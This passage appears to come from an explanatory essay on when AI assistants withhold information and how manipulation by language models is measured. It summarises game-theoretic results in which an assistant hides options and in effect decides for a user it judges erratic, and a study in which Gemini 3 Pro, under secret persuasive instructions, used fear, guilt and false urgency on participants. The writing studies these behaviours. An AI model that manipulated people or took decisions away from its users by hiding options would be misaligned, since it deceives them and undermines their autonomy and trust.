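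The third reason is that people make mistakes, and extra detail can cause more of them. Someone has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual explains which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people are noisily rational, so that they choose wrongly more often when less seems to be at stake. With a rationality of $\beta=1$, the average values are

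$$\begin{aligned}\text{summary:}\quad & 4\times\frac{e^4}{e^4+1}\approx3.93\\[4pt] \text{manual:}\quad & \tfrac12\left(1\times\frac{e}{e+1}+7\times\frac{e^7}{e^7+1}\right)\approx3.86\end{aligned}$$

Readers of the summary expect the better setting to be worth 4 and choose it 98 per cent of the time. Readers of the manual almost always choose correctly when 7 is at stake, but only 73 per cent of the time when 1 is at stake. Readers therefore do slightly better with the summary, even though it gives them less information.

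Emmons and colleagues also proved when an assistant no longer needs to withhold anything:

| Why the assistant withholds information | When it no longer needs to |
|---|---|
| It knows something that the person doesn't | It has no private knowledge, or it can tell her everything at no cost |
| It wants to learn her preferences | She uses her choices to signal them, or each can tell the other everything at no cost |
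| She makes mistakes | No guarantee for noisy choosers: some games require withholding at every level of noise |

The condition about free communication is hard to meet, even though the storage agent can write to its supervisor, because reading takes her time and she may not understand what it writes. Emmons and colleagues expect assistants to withhold information in practice for this reason.

In a simulation, a person chose among five products, each with one quality that she could see and another that only the assistant might see. The assistant could hide products from her. When it knew nothing extra, every product it hid made the average result worse. The more it knew, the more it helped to hide some. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as many as possible, in effect choosing for her. One concern is that an assistant that thinks poorly of its user's judgement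 therefore has a defensible reason to take decisions away from her.

Emmons and colleagues' most useful result for an understanding penalty depends on the person knowing the assistant's policy. If she knows that it always removes incompatible versions, she can learn something from the shortened list that she couldn't learn from the full one. They prove that every such game has a best solution in which the assistant withholds nothing, counting what she can infer from its policy. They also show that if she knows the policy, she can still form accurate probabilities about the world, although she may be less certain than she would be with full information.

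The agent needn't report every migration plan it rejected. It can send a short list and say that it left out the plans that failed a compatibility test. If it also left out plans because they saved too little, it has to say that too. A question about how the agent chose what to leave out would fit well in a penalty limited to aims and methods, and reports could still be short.

### Measuring manipulation in people

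Developers need a working definition of manipulation even while philosophers disagree about it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) notes that several AI developers now refer to manipulation or related ideas in public documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The European Union's AI Act takes a narrow approach, prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

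Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define manipulation as influence that circumvents or weakens someone's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons and is open about its goals. They count attempted manipulation as a harm in itself, so they measured both how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics (propensity) and how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy).

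Nine studies included 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant gave an opinion from 0 to 100 on a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements. About a third then read one-sided information cards. The others had at least five exchanges with an AI model that followed secret instructions to argue for one side. For half of these people, the instructions also required particular manipulative tactics, while for the other half they prohibited inventing misinformation or deceiving. Participants then gave their opinion again and had chances to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

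Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of responses when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8 per cent when they didn't. In separate conversations with simulated people, the rates were 64.5 and 22.3 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent when the model was asked only to help someone decide. Giving the model a side to argue for was apparently enough to produce some manipulative tactics, even when it was told not to deceive.

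The effects on people are expressed as odds ratios. A figure above 1 means that the outcome was more likely after talking to the model than after reading the cards:

| Outcome and instructions | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides; model told to manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Changed sides; model told only to argue a side | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
| Held the same view more strongly; told to manipulate | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |
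| Held the same view more strongly; told only to argue a side | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Committed money; told to manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Committed money; told only to argue a side | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.02 |

In the finance studies, 62 per cent of the people who began on the opposite side changed their minds after talking to the model told not to deceive, compared with 35 per cent of those who read the cards. When the model was told to manipulate, the figure rose only to 65 per cent. In the policy studies, the model used far more manipulative tactics when told to, but it was not significantly more persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and attacks on other groups with more.

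A developer therefore can't use the number of tactics to predict how far people will move. How far they move doesn't show whether they were manipulated either, because the cards were a dull alternative to a conversation, which may simply have helped people understand the two funds.

The tactics were also hard to identify. The judging model was correct on about 95 per cent of clear examples, but on difficult ones it matched ordinary people's labels only 57 per cent of the time. Experts' agreement with the judging model was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and their agreement with ordinary people was slightly below zero. Training a model against such a judge would penalise tactics that people can't agree on.

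One survey question came close to measuring belief error about the model's aim. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. In fact it had orders to push them towards one side:

| Instructions to the model | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argue a side and manipulate | 3.50 | 3.82 | 2.99 |
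| Argue a side without deceiving | 3.64 | 3.80 | 2.73 |

On average, people in the finance and policy studies leaned towards a false view of what the model was trying to do. The model changed beliefs most in finance, where people trusted its motives most, and least in health, where they trusted them least. With only three topics, this pattern could easily be a coincidence, and the health conversations were more repetitive. A simple test would be to tell half the participants about the secret instructions before the conversation and see how much of the model's influence disappears.
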